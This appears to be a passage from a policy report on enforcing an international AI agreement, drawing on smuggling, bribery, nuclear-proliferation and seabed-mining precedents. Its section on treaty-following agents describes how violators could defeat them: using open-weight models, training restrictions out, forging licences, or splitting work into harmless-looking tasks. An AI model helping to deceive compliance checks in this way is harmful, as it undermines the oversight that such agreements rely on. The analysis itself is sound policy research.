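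An AI agreement would first need a common definition of the offence, so that dual criminality could never block a request between parties. It should then require each party to take jurisdiction over any suspect it finds. If Quillon's engineer fled to a fifth country that had joined the agreement, that country would have to send her to Arvenia or put the case to its own prosecutors. A party whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens could still comply by trying them at home.

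However, trials far from the evidence are harder to win. The engineer's prosecutors would need the logs from Corvia and witnesses from Arvenia, so the clause is of little use without quick legal assistance. It also doesn't help with suspects who are in a country outside the agreement or whose government shelters them.

### What happened to A. Q. Khan's suppliers

A. Q. Khan's private nuclear supply network is probably the closest precedent for a large illicit buying network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in enriching uranium and took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. He went on to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya through businessmen and workshops in several countries.

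Intelligence agencies exposed A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, rather than customs officers. The CIA and British intelligence had watched it for years and recruited at least one insider. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

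A Malaysian company had made the parts. The company said it did not know what they were for, and Malaysia did not control their export, so Malaysian police concluded that the company had broken no law. Malaysia held the network's main organiser there without trial until 2008 and passed a law on strategic exports only in 2010.

| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | 18 years, suspended (2007) |
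| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years (2008) |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | 50 months, about the time he had already spent in custody (2012) |
| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | 41 months, also about the time already served (2012) |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | Two years, suspended (2012) |

Secrecy was one reason these sentences were light for helping a dictator towards a nuclear bomb. The Tinner family had worked with the CIA, and in 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of case files, which included nuclear weapon designs. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 because prosecutors had not given the defence all the documents. Most of the other defendants got reduced sentences by pleading guilty.

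Khan himself confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan spent about five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

The operation still achieved its main purpose, because the seizure helped end Libya's programme and broke up the network years before most of the trials finished. Enforcers of an AI agreement might get similar results from intelligence they could never use in court. But seizing chips on their way to a hidden data centre would not recover a model already trained on chips from an earlier shipment.

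### Linwei Ding and stolen AI secrets

A network can also steal designs and methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and it carries up to 15 years in prison per count.

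Ding took more than two thousand pages about the chips and software that Google uses to run its AI data centres. He began copying them to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. While still employed by Google, he founded a start-up in China. Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of that company, and then discovered the main batch of uploads at the end of December 2023, eight months after he had stopped copying.

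An AI agreement could use trade secrets law only against outsiders and disloyal staff, because the law protects a secret on behalf of its owner. It would not stop Quillon from giving its own forbidden model to a partner abroad. The implementing statute would need a separate offence of transferring a model or a banned method, whoever owns it. Acting quickly would matter even more for a model than for Google's designs, because a buyer with enough chips can run a stolen model the same day, whereas Ding's start-up would still have had to build a data centre.

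### The chance of being caught

The standard estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from resellers' offers, press reports and other indirect signs. Grunewald has since estimated that smuggled chips, together with chips that Chinese companies rented legally, provide almost half of China's AI computing.

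By a rough calculation, between a tenth and a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 have led to American charges. This assumes that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, the middle estimate, in each year, and that the shipments in the Super Micro, Lui and Houston cases all fell in those years. At about $31,000 per H100, the price that Scher and colleagues use, the $970 million in these cases would buy about 31,000 chips, counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers from spring 2025. If all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers were smuggled, the total would be about 95,000.

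That share is higher than one might expect, and close to the one-in-five chance used earlier to work out how large a fine would have to be. But it is a share of chips, not of smugglers, and the Super Micro case accounts for most of it. Without that case, the share would be about 5 per cent. All of these figures would be lower after accounting for newer chips, which cost more than H100s, and lower still if the true total is several hundred thousand chips a year. Charges can also take years to lead to punishment, or never do so. Sun will be sentenced more than two years after the shipments of spring 2025, and Chang may never stand trial.

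Some of these schemes were discovered partly by luck. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026), the coast guard came across the server scheme while pursuing a drugs case. The companies' own checks had not stopped it because the people who carried them out were allegedly among those responsible.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, is also small. Its budget for the 2025 financial year was about $191 million, less than half the value of the Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks. It had fewer than 600 staff to administer and enforce controls on everything from chips to machine tools. In 2025 a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, but new officers need time to learn the job, and those posted abroad need the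 host government's permission to inspect anything.

A one-in-five chance of prison may deter some smugglers, though a few people splitting $21 million have a strong incentive to take the risk. That chance is much less reassuring to a government trying to keep chips out of a forbidden training run, because in most of these cases the chips had arrived before anyone was charged. Taiwan did best, stopping 56 of 130 servers. American inspectors can't look for the rest inside China. Under an AI agreement that included China, they could search there, and smuggled chips would have to stay hidden for as long as someone was using them.

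## Can the law reach small groups that need no large data centre?

Prosecutors have mostly charged smugglers who moved hardware in bulk, which left invoices, warehouses and insiders for investigators to find. Suppose instead that three engineers leave Quillon and put sixteen H100s in a rented office. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that is the largest cluster anyone may run without declaring it. The danger they pose depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

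### Sixteen chips and better methods

Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, if they use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Few groups would wait two years for a model. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in three years, matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The same sixteen chips would finish that in 27 days. The run would still be illegal without approval, but no one would be monitoring the chips.

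This calculation holds the hardware constant, which is reasonable because the draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts for more. It also assumes that the engineers learn the new methods, which requires someone to publish or leak them. The least certain assumption is the rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. The highest estimate, sixtyfold, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

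| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after three years for what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, which probably means that nobody should project the highest estimate three years ahead. Small groups may also gain less than the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A group that can't enlarge its runs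 would miss gains of this kind. However, the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the runs that matter here.

Better training data, including text written by stronger models, may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computing. The engineers could use the same method if they had access to a strong model, and a cap that counts only their own FLOP would leave out the computing used to train that model.

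The drafters are more worried about models that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would take about seven years before a month on sixteen H100s could match a run of that size. If it falls tenfold, it would take less than three and a half. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that limits on computing would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for instance once a single consumer graphics card was enough.

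### Released weights, stolen weights and shared training

The engineers may not need to train a model from scratch. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that it can run on a cluster of only a few.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests.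 Even with the longest of these gaps, a government would have less than a year between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its release to everyone.

A law can forbid a known company to publish its next model. The United States considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). No law can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and even under the draft's limits on further training, engineers could use up to 10²² FLOP to alter one without permission. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that models running on consumer machines cannot be monitored at any shared point, so the only remaining option is to control the hardware.

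Theft would have the same effect as publication. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. That model was weak by today's standards and Meta had already shared it widely, so the leak is little evidence of how well companies guard their best systems. But the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

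Training can also be spread over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The first kind poses no new problem for enforcement, because the company still has an address and a licence to lose. The second kind has grown quickly:

- *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while participants joined and left freely. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the draft's ban.
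- *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run by 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, over 40 days. It took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which the engineers' sixteen H100s could do in 19 days.

Home internet connections are slow, so both projects limit how much data the machines exchange. Agora gives each machine one part of the model and compresses what passes between the parts. In Covenant-72B's network, each participant trains alone for a while and then sends a compressed summary of what it has learned. Training separately wastes some computing, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a network of 10,000 machines might need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. In December 2025 the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier runs. Their computing was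 growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, because few projects could gather enough chips.

The draft's wording already covers such networks. Its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", so volunteers with more than sixteen H100-equivalents between them would be running an undeclared cluster. Deciding whom to prosecute is harder, because in Agora's design nobody ever has the whole model. A statute could make organising the run the main offence and punish contributors only if they knew what they had joined. The present projects would be easy to stop, since named companies run them and publish the results. A secret network would have to recruit hundreds of strangers, any of whom could report it to the police.

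### What the intermediaries could do

Small groups still have to rent, buy or download what they need, and the firms that serve them are easier to find than the groups themselves.

**Cloud providers.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help hackers. The proposal drew partly on a 2023 presidential order, which the government revoked in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The department had not issued a final rule by then, so the proposal bound nobody. The proposal would not have caught the engineers anyway, because the order set its provisional threshold for a reportable model at 10²⁶ operations, which sixteen H100s would take 200 years to reach. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also starts far above their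 level.

A rule for small groups would have to cover much smaller customers. Reaching 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which would cost $8,400 at $3 an hour. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. This would catch a careless group that rented everything from one company in its own name. The engineers could avoid it by renting 700 hours from each of four providers, unless the providers shared their records. But sharing would create a central file on every start-up and university group that uses a few thousand chip-hours, nearly all of them innocent. Software can tell training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what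 they are doing.

**Chip sellers.** The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered compulsory registration but left it out because they expected few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had listed the clusters. Barnett would go further and restrict direct purchases by small buyers, who would use chips through the cloud instead. Registration would probably expose a group that built a cluster from new chips, but it would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the rule and many gaming cards. It would also put law-abiding buyers on a government list. Under Barnett's plan, a university would also depend on a cloud company for experiments that it can now run on its own chips.

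**Sites that host models.** A national law could implement the draft's rule against hosting banned research by requiring websites to remove listed models when told to, and to ask uploaders how much computing they used. Removal would make a dangerous model harder to find and would stop casual users, but it would do little against people who already have a copy. When the US State Department told the group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable gun in 2013, people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. Automatic matching of known files would also miss retrained models, because their files would be different.

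The harm to open research would depend on what the list covers. Mozilla describes speech models for the Māori language and a tool that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease offline. Neither is close to having a dangerous ability, but a website facing heavy fines might delete anything it hadn't checked. Safety researchers also need downloadable models, because they can't examine the inside of a model they can use only through a company's service. A narrow list, with penalties only for ignoring a specific notice, would avoid most of this harm.

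**Payment firms.** Banks and card companies could refuse payments from blacklisted people to cloud providers and chip dealers. That would be useful after investigators had identified a group. Payment records look like a weak way to find one, because a payment of a few thousand dollars to a cloud company is ordinary and the bank can't see what the chips computed. Covenant-72B's network ran on a blockchain, so a bank might see nothing. Searching everyone's payments for signs of AI training would also expose a great deal about people's private lives and produce very few leads.

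Of the four, the duties on cloud providers and chip sellers seem the most worthwhile, because computing is the one thing a group planning a large run can't do without. These duties become less useful as the amount of computing a group needs falls, and they do almost nothing about a group that downloads a finished model and runs it on chips it already owns.

### AI agents that refuse

Another idea is to build the restraint into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. The proposal covers agents that governments deploy and explicitly leaves private users for later. A licensing law could extend the idea to private users by requiring every commercial coding agent to refuse work on unlicensed training runs.

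This might hinder the three engineers considerably, because AI agents now do much of the programming such a project needs, and without them a small group would need more people or more time. It would also address Barnett's worry that rules aimed at human researchers will matter less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

The main weakness is that the violator chooses the model. The engineers could use an open-weight model that never had the restriction, or train the restriction out of one that did. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that such models were easier to manipulate. The engineers could also deceive a compliant agent by giving it a forged licence or by splitting the work into small tasks that each look harmless. An agent suspicious enough to prevent this would also refuse lawful researchers.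 The requirement would therefore mostly restrain people who use commercial services honestly, plus violators who want the best model and can't wait several months for a comparable open one.

### Would the engineers fear prison?

Scher and colleagues argue that criminal law would still be a strong deterrent, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a paid job. Researchers also build their careers on publication, and they could not publish illegal results under their own names. Scher and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, and most of them could earn a very good living legally. The threat of prison could therefore keep them out of a secret project much more easily than it deters smugglers.

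The opposing view is that the law has to deter everyone, because a few determined people may be enough to defeat its purpose. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and the prospect of prison didn't stop them from making sarin. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Almost none of them could advance the state of the art, but copying a published method takes much less skill than inventing it, and AI agents further reduce the skill needed.

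The two views are partly about different people. The threat of prison probably works well on the researchers who invent training methods but badly on a fanatic who uses them. The fanatic depends on the researchers' methods, so if the law kept most researchers from developing and publishing more efficient ones, the yearly fall in the table would slow down, and the engineers with sixteen H100s would stay years away from a dangerous model. Slowing that fall would be the law's greatest effect on small groups, but it requires the restrictions on research that are hardest to defend in court. It would also come too late for any dangerous model whose weights were already public.

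## What can be done when a violator's own government will not act?

A leading AI company may have several ministers on its side, unlike the three engineers, who have nobody in government to protect them. Suppose Quillon has become Arvenia's largest exporter and writes software for its air defences. A prosecutor has the logs of Quillon's illegal training run and the email ordering it. The defence minister says a trial would expose military secrets, the finance minister says it would put 30,000 jobs at risk, and the prosecutor drops the case.

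Arvenia has the best claim to try Quillon, because the company, its managers and the evidence are all there. It would also lose the most from a conviction. Governments already rely on AI companies for defence work. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The other parties to an AI agreement could accuse Arvenia of breaching its due diligence duty, but they would struggle to prove it, since almost every legal system lets prosecutors drop cases, often with little explanation.

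### The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

The best treaty response to this problem so far is the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In force since 1999, it requires parties to punish people and companies that bribe foreign officials. Governments had a similar conflict of interest over bribery, because a bribe that wins a contract abroad can bring jobs home. Several European countries had even let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income.

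Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable by whatever legal means its system allows. Article 5 leaves prosecutors their usual discretion but says they must not be influenced by "national economic interest", the effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the accused. Under an AI agreement with the same clause, Arvenia's finance minister could not lawfully get the case dropped by arguing that prosecution would threaten jobs.

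The parties also review each other. Officials from two countries lead each review, visit the country under review and question its prosecutors, companies and journalists. The group that runs the reviews also tracks bribery allegations in the press and asks what the country did about each one. No country can veto the findings, and the group publishes every report, according to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026).

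These reviews find problems that counting statutes would not reveal. MLex's *Belgian companies not 'incentivized' to fight bribery, says OECD group* (2025) reports that the group found Belgium had sanctioned no company for foreign bribery since 2013, despite significant legal reforms. The group asked Belgium to report back in March 2027 (OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025)). In Italy, the time limit for prosecuting a company was five years, compared with 15 for a person. Many cases had therefore expired, and in one, individuals faced prosecution after the company had escaped it, according to the National Law Review.

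### BAE Systems

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating whether the arms maker BAE Systems had paid bribes to win contracts in Saudi Arabia. By late 2006 the investigators were close to seeing Swiss bank records. Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism and to abandon a planned purchase of Typhoon fighter jets. Britain's ambassador told the office's director, Robert Wardle, that British lives were at risk, and in December 2006 Wardle dropped the Saudi investigation.

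The attorney general told parliament that commercial interests had carried no weight. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoon jets the following September. The order doesn't prove he was wrong, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a rule about motives, because any officials who had considered the jet sale had every reason to talk only about terrorism.

Two campaign groups challenged the decision. The High Court ruled in their favour in April 2008, finding that Wardle had given in to a threat without doing enough to resist it. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that Wardle could lawfully weigh the danger to life. The judges did not settle whether article 5, which doesn't mention national security, allows a government to consider it, because Wardle had said he would have made the same decision even if the convention forbade it.

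The treaty still had some effect. The OECD group criticised Britain in 2007 and again in 2008, when it warned that foreign business partners might start to scrutinise British companies more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. British law reformers had been working on the subject for years, so the group probably just sped up the Act. The same year, BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, including making false statements about its compliance programme. It paid $400 million but did not admit bribery. American prosecutors had more leverage than the OECD group because BAE sold a great deal to the Pentagon.

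Canada shows how article 5 can work better. In 2018 the prime minister's office pressed the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to let the engineering company SNC-Lavalin settle charges over bribes in Libya, partly to protect jobs. Canada had written article 5 into its law on settlements, so prosecutors could not consider the national economic interest in a foreign bribery case. Wilson-Raybould refused to intervene. She lost her post in January 2019, but the prosecution continued, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud that December.

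An AI agreement would have to specify whether a government may decline to prosecute for reasons of national security, since a government could cite security in almost every case involving advanced AI. The major powers would probably not join an agreement that ruled this out. The agreement could instead let a government stop a prosecution on security grounds only if it told the other parties within days and let inspectors confirm that the model had been destroyed. Arvenia could then protect its secrets and even its company, but it could not keep the illegally trained model.

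### How much the parties enforce

By the end of 2024, the parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention had criminally sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery, according to the OECD. They had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil or administrative proceedings. The criminal sanctions on companies average about twelve a year across 46 parties. Sixteen parties had never reported a sanction of any kind, and a few countries, especially the United States and Germany, had imposed many of the sanctions. New criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

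Nobody knows how many bribes companies paid, so we can't tell from these figures what share the authorities punished. But it is unlikely that companies from sixteen countries paid no detectable bribes in a quarter of a century. Peer review has exposed governments that don't prosecute, but some of them still don't.

Prosecution by another country may push a violator's own government to act. The political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found in 2011 that a country was about twenty times as likely to enforce its own bribery law after American authorities had pursued one of its companies. Part of this increase may have other causes, since the Americans often shared evidence and may have picked companies from countries that were about to act anyway. Still, a government that wants to protect its companies has a good reason to prosecute them itself if they would otherwise pay a larger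 fine to a foreign treasury.

That mechanism depends on some country being willing to act first. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American foreign bribery law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors resumed work in June under guidelines that tell them to consider, among other things, whether a bribe harmed identifiable American competitors. Both steps are hard to reconcile with article 5, but the OECD group has no power to overrule them. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if the country that prosecuted the most foreign companies also had the most to gain from sparing its own.

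### Li Fangwei

Foreign prosecutors could act against BAE because it had a large business in the United States. Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, had much less to lose there. American officials accused him of supplying Iran's ballistic missile programme with materials such as special alloys and graphite. The United States sanctioned his company in 2006, and its diplomats repeatedly asked Beijing to stop him.

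In April 2014 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Li that included fraud, money laundering and sanctions violations. They claimed jurisdiction because his front companies had moved dollars through American banks. The government offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest and seized almost $7 million from accounts that foreign banks held in the United States. It also blacklisted eight more of his companies.

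China never handed Li over to the United States. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and China's foreign ministry objected to sanctions based on American domestic law. But the UN Security Council had required every country to stop missile-related supplies to Iran since 2006, so China had a duty to act regardless of its view of American law. The United States was still imposing new sanctions on Li in 2019.

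The charges probably made his business slower and more expensive, since he had to keep creating companies and finding banks. Such delays help against a missile programme that needs new parts every year, but much less against an AI developer that already has its chips. Quillon's managers could finish their run and live comfortably in Arvenia, as long as they did not travel or keep money abroad.

### Could an international court try the company?

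The International Criminal Court was designed for cases where governments don't act. It may take a case only if the countries with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to prosecute, a principle called complementarity. Signs of unwillingness include unjustified delay and a trial meant to shield the accused. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce (2025) suggests that an AI agreement could borrow this principle, along with the court's detailed rules on how countries must help it. But he doesn't think it is politically feasible to give an international criminal court power over dangerous AI development.

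The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies. At the 1998 conference that wrote its statute, France led a proposal to include companies, but many national legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable, and the negotiators dropped the proposal. The court also has no police. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but when he visited Mongolia the next year, Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him. Neither the United States nor China has joined. The court's most useful lesson may be that political protection can end. The Philippines left the court in 2019 under President Rodrigo Duterte, but a later government arrested him and sent him to The Hague in March 2025.

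An older alternative is for a foreign power to try the executives itself, as the United States did with those of IG Farben, a German chemical company that had used slave labour at a factory beside Auschwitz. In 1947 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg put 23 of them on trial, and it convicted 13 the following year. The company was not a defendant, although the judges described it as the instrument through which the men had committed their crimes. The Allies had already seized its assets and later split it into several firms, including Bayer and BASF. The longest sentence was eight years, and all the men were free by the early 1950s. One of them, Fritz ter Meer, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956. Even these limited results were possible only because foreign armies had replaced the German government.

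The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would add a criminal chamber to a planned African court, with the power to convict companies as well as people. Under the protocol, a company can be treated as knowing something even if the relevant information is divided among its staff. If Quillon's engineers knew how many FLOP a run had used and its lawyers knew the licensed limit, the company would be treated as knowing that it was over the limit, even if nobody knew both numbers. This rule would be useful in any AI statute, because large developers divide up their work in this way.

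The protocol is far short of the 15 ratifications it needs. Its drafters also gave sitting heads of state and senior officials immunity, which would protect the people who might have ordered a prosecutor to drop the case. The clearest example so far of an international tribunal convicting a company is a minor one from 2016, when the Special Tribunal for Lebanon fined the publisher Akhbar Beirut €6,000 for contempt after its newspaper identified alleged witnesses.

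Citizens could also take the reluctant government to court. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights tribunals could hear claims that a state has failed to regulate the existential risk from AI, as some already have for climate change. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little to cut greenhouse gas emissions. A similar judgment might force a European government to pass an AI statute, though probably not to prosecute a particular company in time to matter. Neither the United States nor China accepts the jurisdiction of a human rights court.

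### Superintelligence as a crime against humanity

In a footnote to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues make the more radical suggestion that governments might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". They don't define the offence further.

The current definition of a crime against humanity would not cover a training run. It requires an act such as murder or enslavement, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A training run is not such an attack, even if the resulting model might later carry one out. Governments would therefore have to create a new crime rather than interpret the existing one broadly.

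The main advantage would be that many countries could prosecute violators, because they apply the universality principle to crimes against humanity. In January 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes in Damascus, while the government he had served was still in power. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, a manager whom Arvenia protected could be arrested when travelling abroad. The rule would also give Dravia, which feared Quillon's model, an accepted ground for applying its law. The International Criminal Court does not accept government orders as a defence to crimes against humanity, so researchers on a state project could not rely on them there. The stigma might also make recruitment harder, since few people want their work associated with crimes such as genocide.

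However, prosecutors would find the crime very hard to prove. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a model meets that definition, and a half-finished model would not meet it. Intent would be even harder to prove. Most developers who want superintelligence believe it will benefit people, so they aren't knowingly acting at humanity's expense. A prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness, which is a weak basis for one of the gravest crimes in law.

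In a related proposal, *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a new crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, separate from genocide and crimes against humanity. This proposal has the same limit, since the crime would cover a sect like Aum Shinrikyo if it tried to build a model to kill everyone, but not a company that took a terrible risk for profit.

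The crime would also be easy to abuse. A government could arrest a rival's engineers at an airport on the pretext of defending humanity, and the rival could quickly retaliate. Researchers who feared arrest might settle permanently in the country that protected them, where they would be harder to influence and less likely to report what they knew. Pearce also notes that people may reasonably see the crimes the court already prosecutes as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development.

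Changing the court's statute would do little about an unwilling government, because the court generally can't apply a newly added crime to the nationals or territory of a member that hasn't accepted the change. Governments are negotiating a separate treaty on crimes against humanity, which would oblige its parties to prosecute or extradite suspects. Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025) explains that governments can propose changes throughout the talks. But proposing a disputed new crime might endanger a treaty that many victims of the existing crimes need.

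A prosecute-or-extradite clause like the one for aircraft hijacking would give most of the benefit with fewer of these problems, because it could cover measurable acts, such as knowingly exceeding the FLOP limit or hiding a cluster. National legislators are already considering severe penalties. A US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban developing superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The treaty clause would still not reach a manager who stayed in Arvenia, but prosecutors could prove a violation with a log and a licence, without having to argue that the work could end the world.

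### Companies under contract to an international agency

Another approach is to make companies answer directly to an international body, as in deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind. To explore it for minerals, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica and sponsorship from a party to the convention, which takes responsibility for supervising the company. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

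Under the contract, the Authority can act against the company even if the sponsor does nothing. It can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or end the contract for serious violations. The company gets rights in return, including access to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not give AI companies access to a similar court.

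In a 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber held that a sponsor must exercise due diligence to make the company comply, and that a private contract alone doesn't meet this duty. The sponsor also has direct duties, such as taking precautions against environmental harm. If the company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. A sponsor that met its duties therefore pays nothing, even if the company is bankrupt and nobody else can pay.

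The chamber also held that poor countries have the same duties as rich ones. It reasoned that companies would otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest, creating "sponsoring States of convenience". An AI agreement should copy that rule, because without it a small country could attract developers by offering weak supervision.

### The Metals Company

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds two exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. After years of negotiation, the Authority has still not finished the rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters. The United States has never joined the convention and has its own 1980 licensing law. The company then applied for an American licence through a third subsidiary. Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More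 Than It Granted* that the area the company applied for overlaps substantially with its contract areas.

The Authority could not stop the United States from considering the application, so it began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In March 2026 it told NORI, the Nauru subsidiary, that the company required "specific attention for possible non-compliance". NORI sued in June, complaining that the Authority had not given it a fair hearing, and the Tongan subsidiary brought a parallel case. These were the first contentious cases in the chamber's history, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

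On 18 July the chamber refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to NORI so that the company could answer them (ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026)). The Authority then extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July. Antsygina explains that the Authority's council could approve the extension because the inquiry had found no violation. The Tongan contract expires on 11 January 2027.

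The company has kept a place in the international system while trying to bypass it. The chamber has not yet decided whether this is allowed. The question is difficult partly because the American applicant and NORI are legally separate companies with the same owner. One judge wrote that the chamber may later consider whether NORI is misusing that separation to evade the treaty. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by making each contract bind the whole corporate group.

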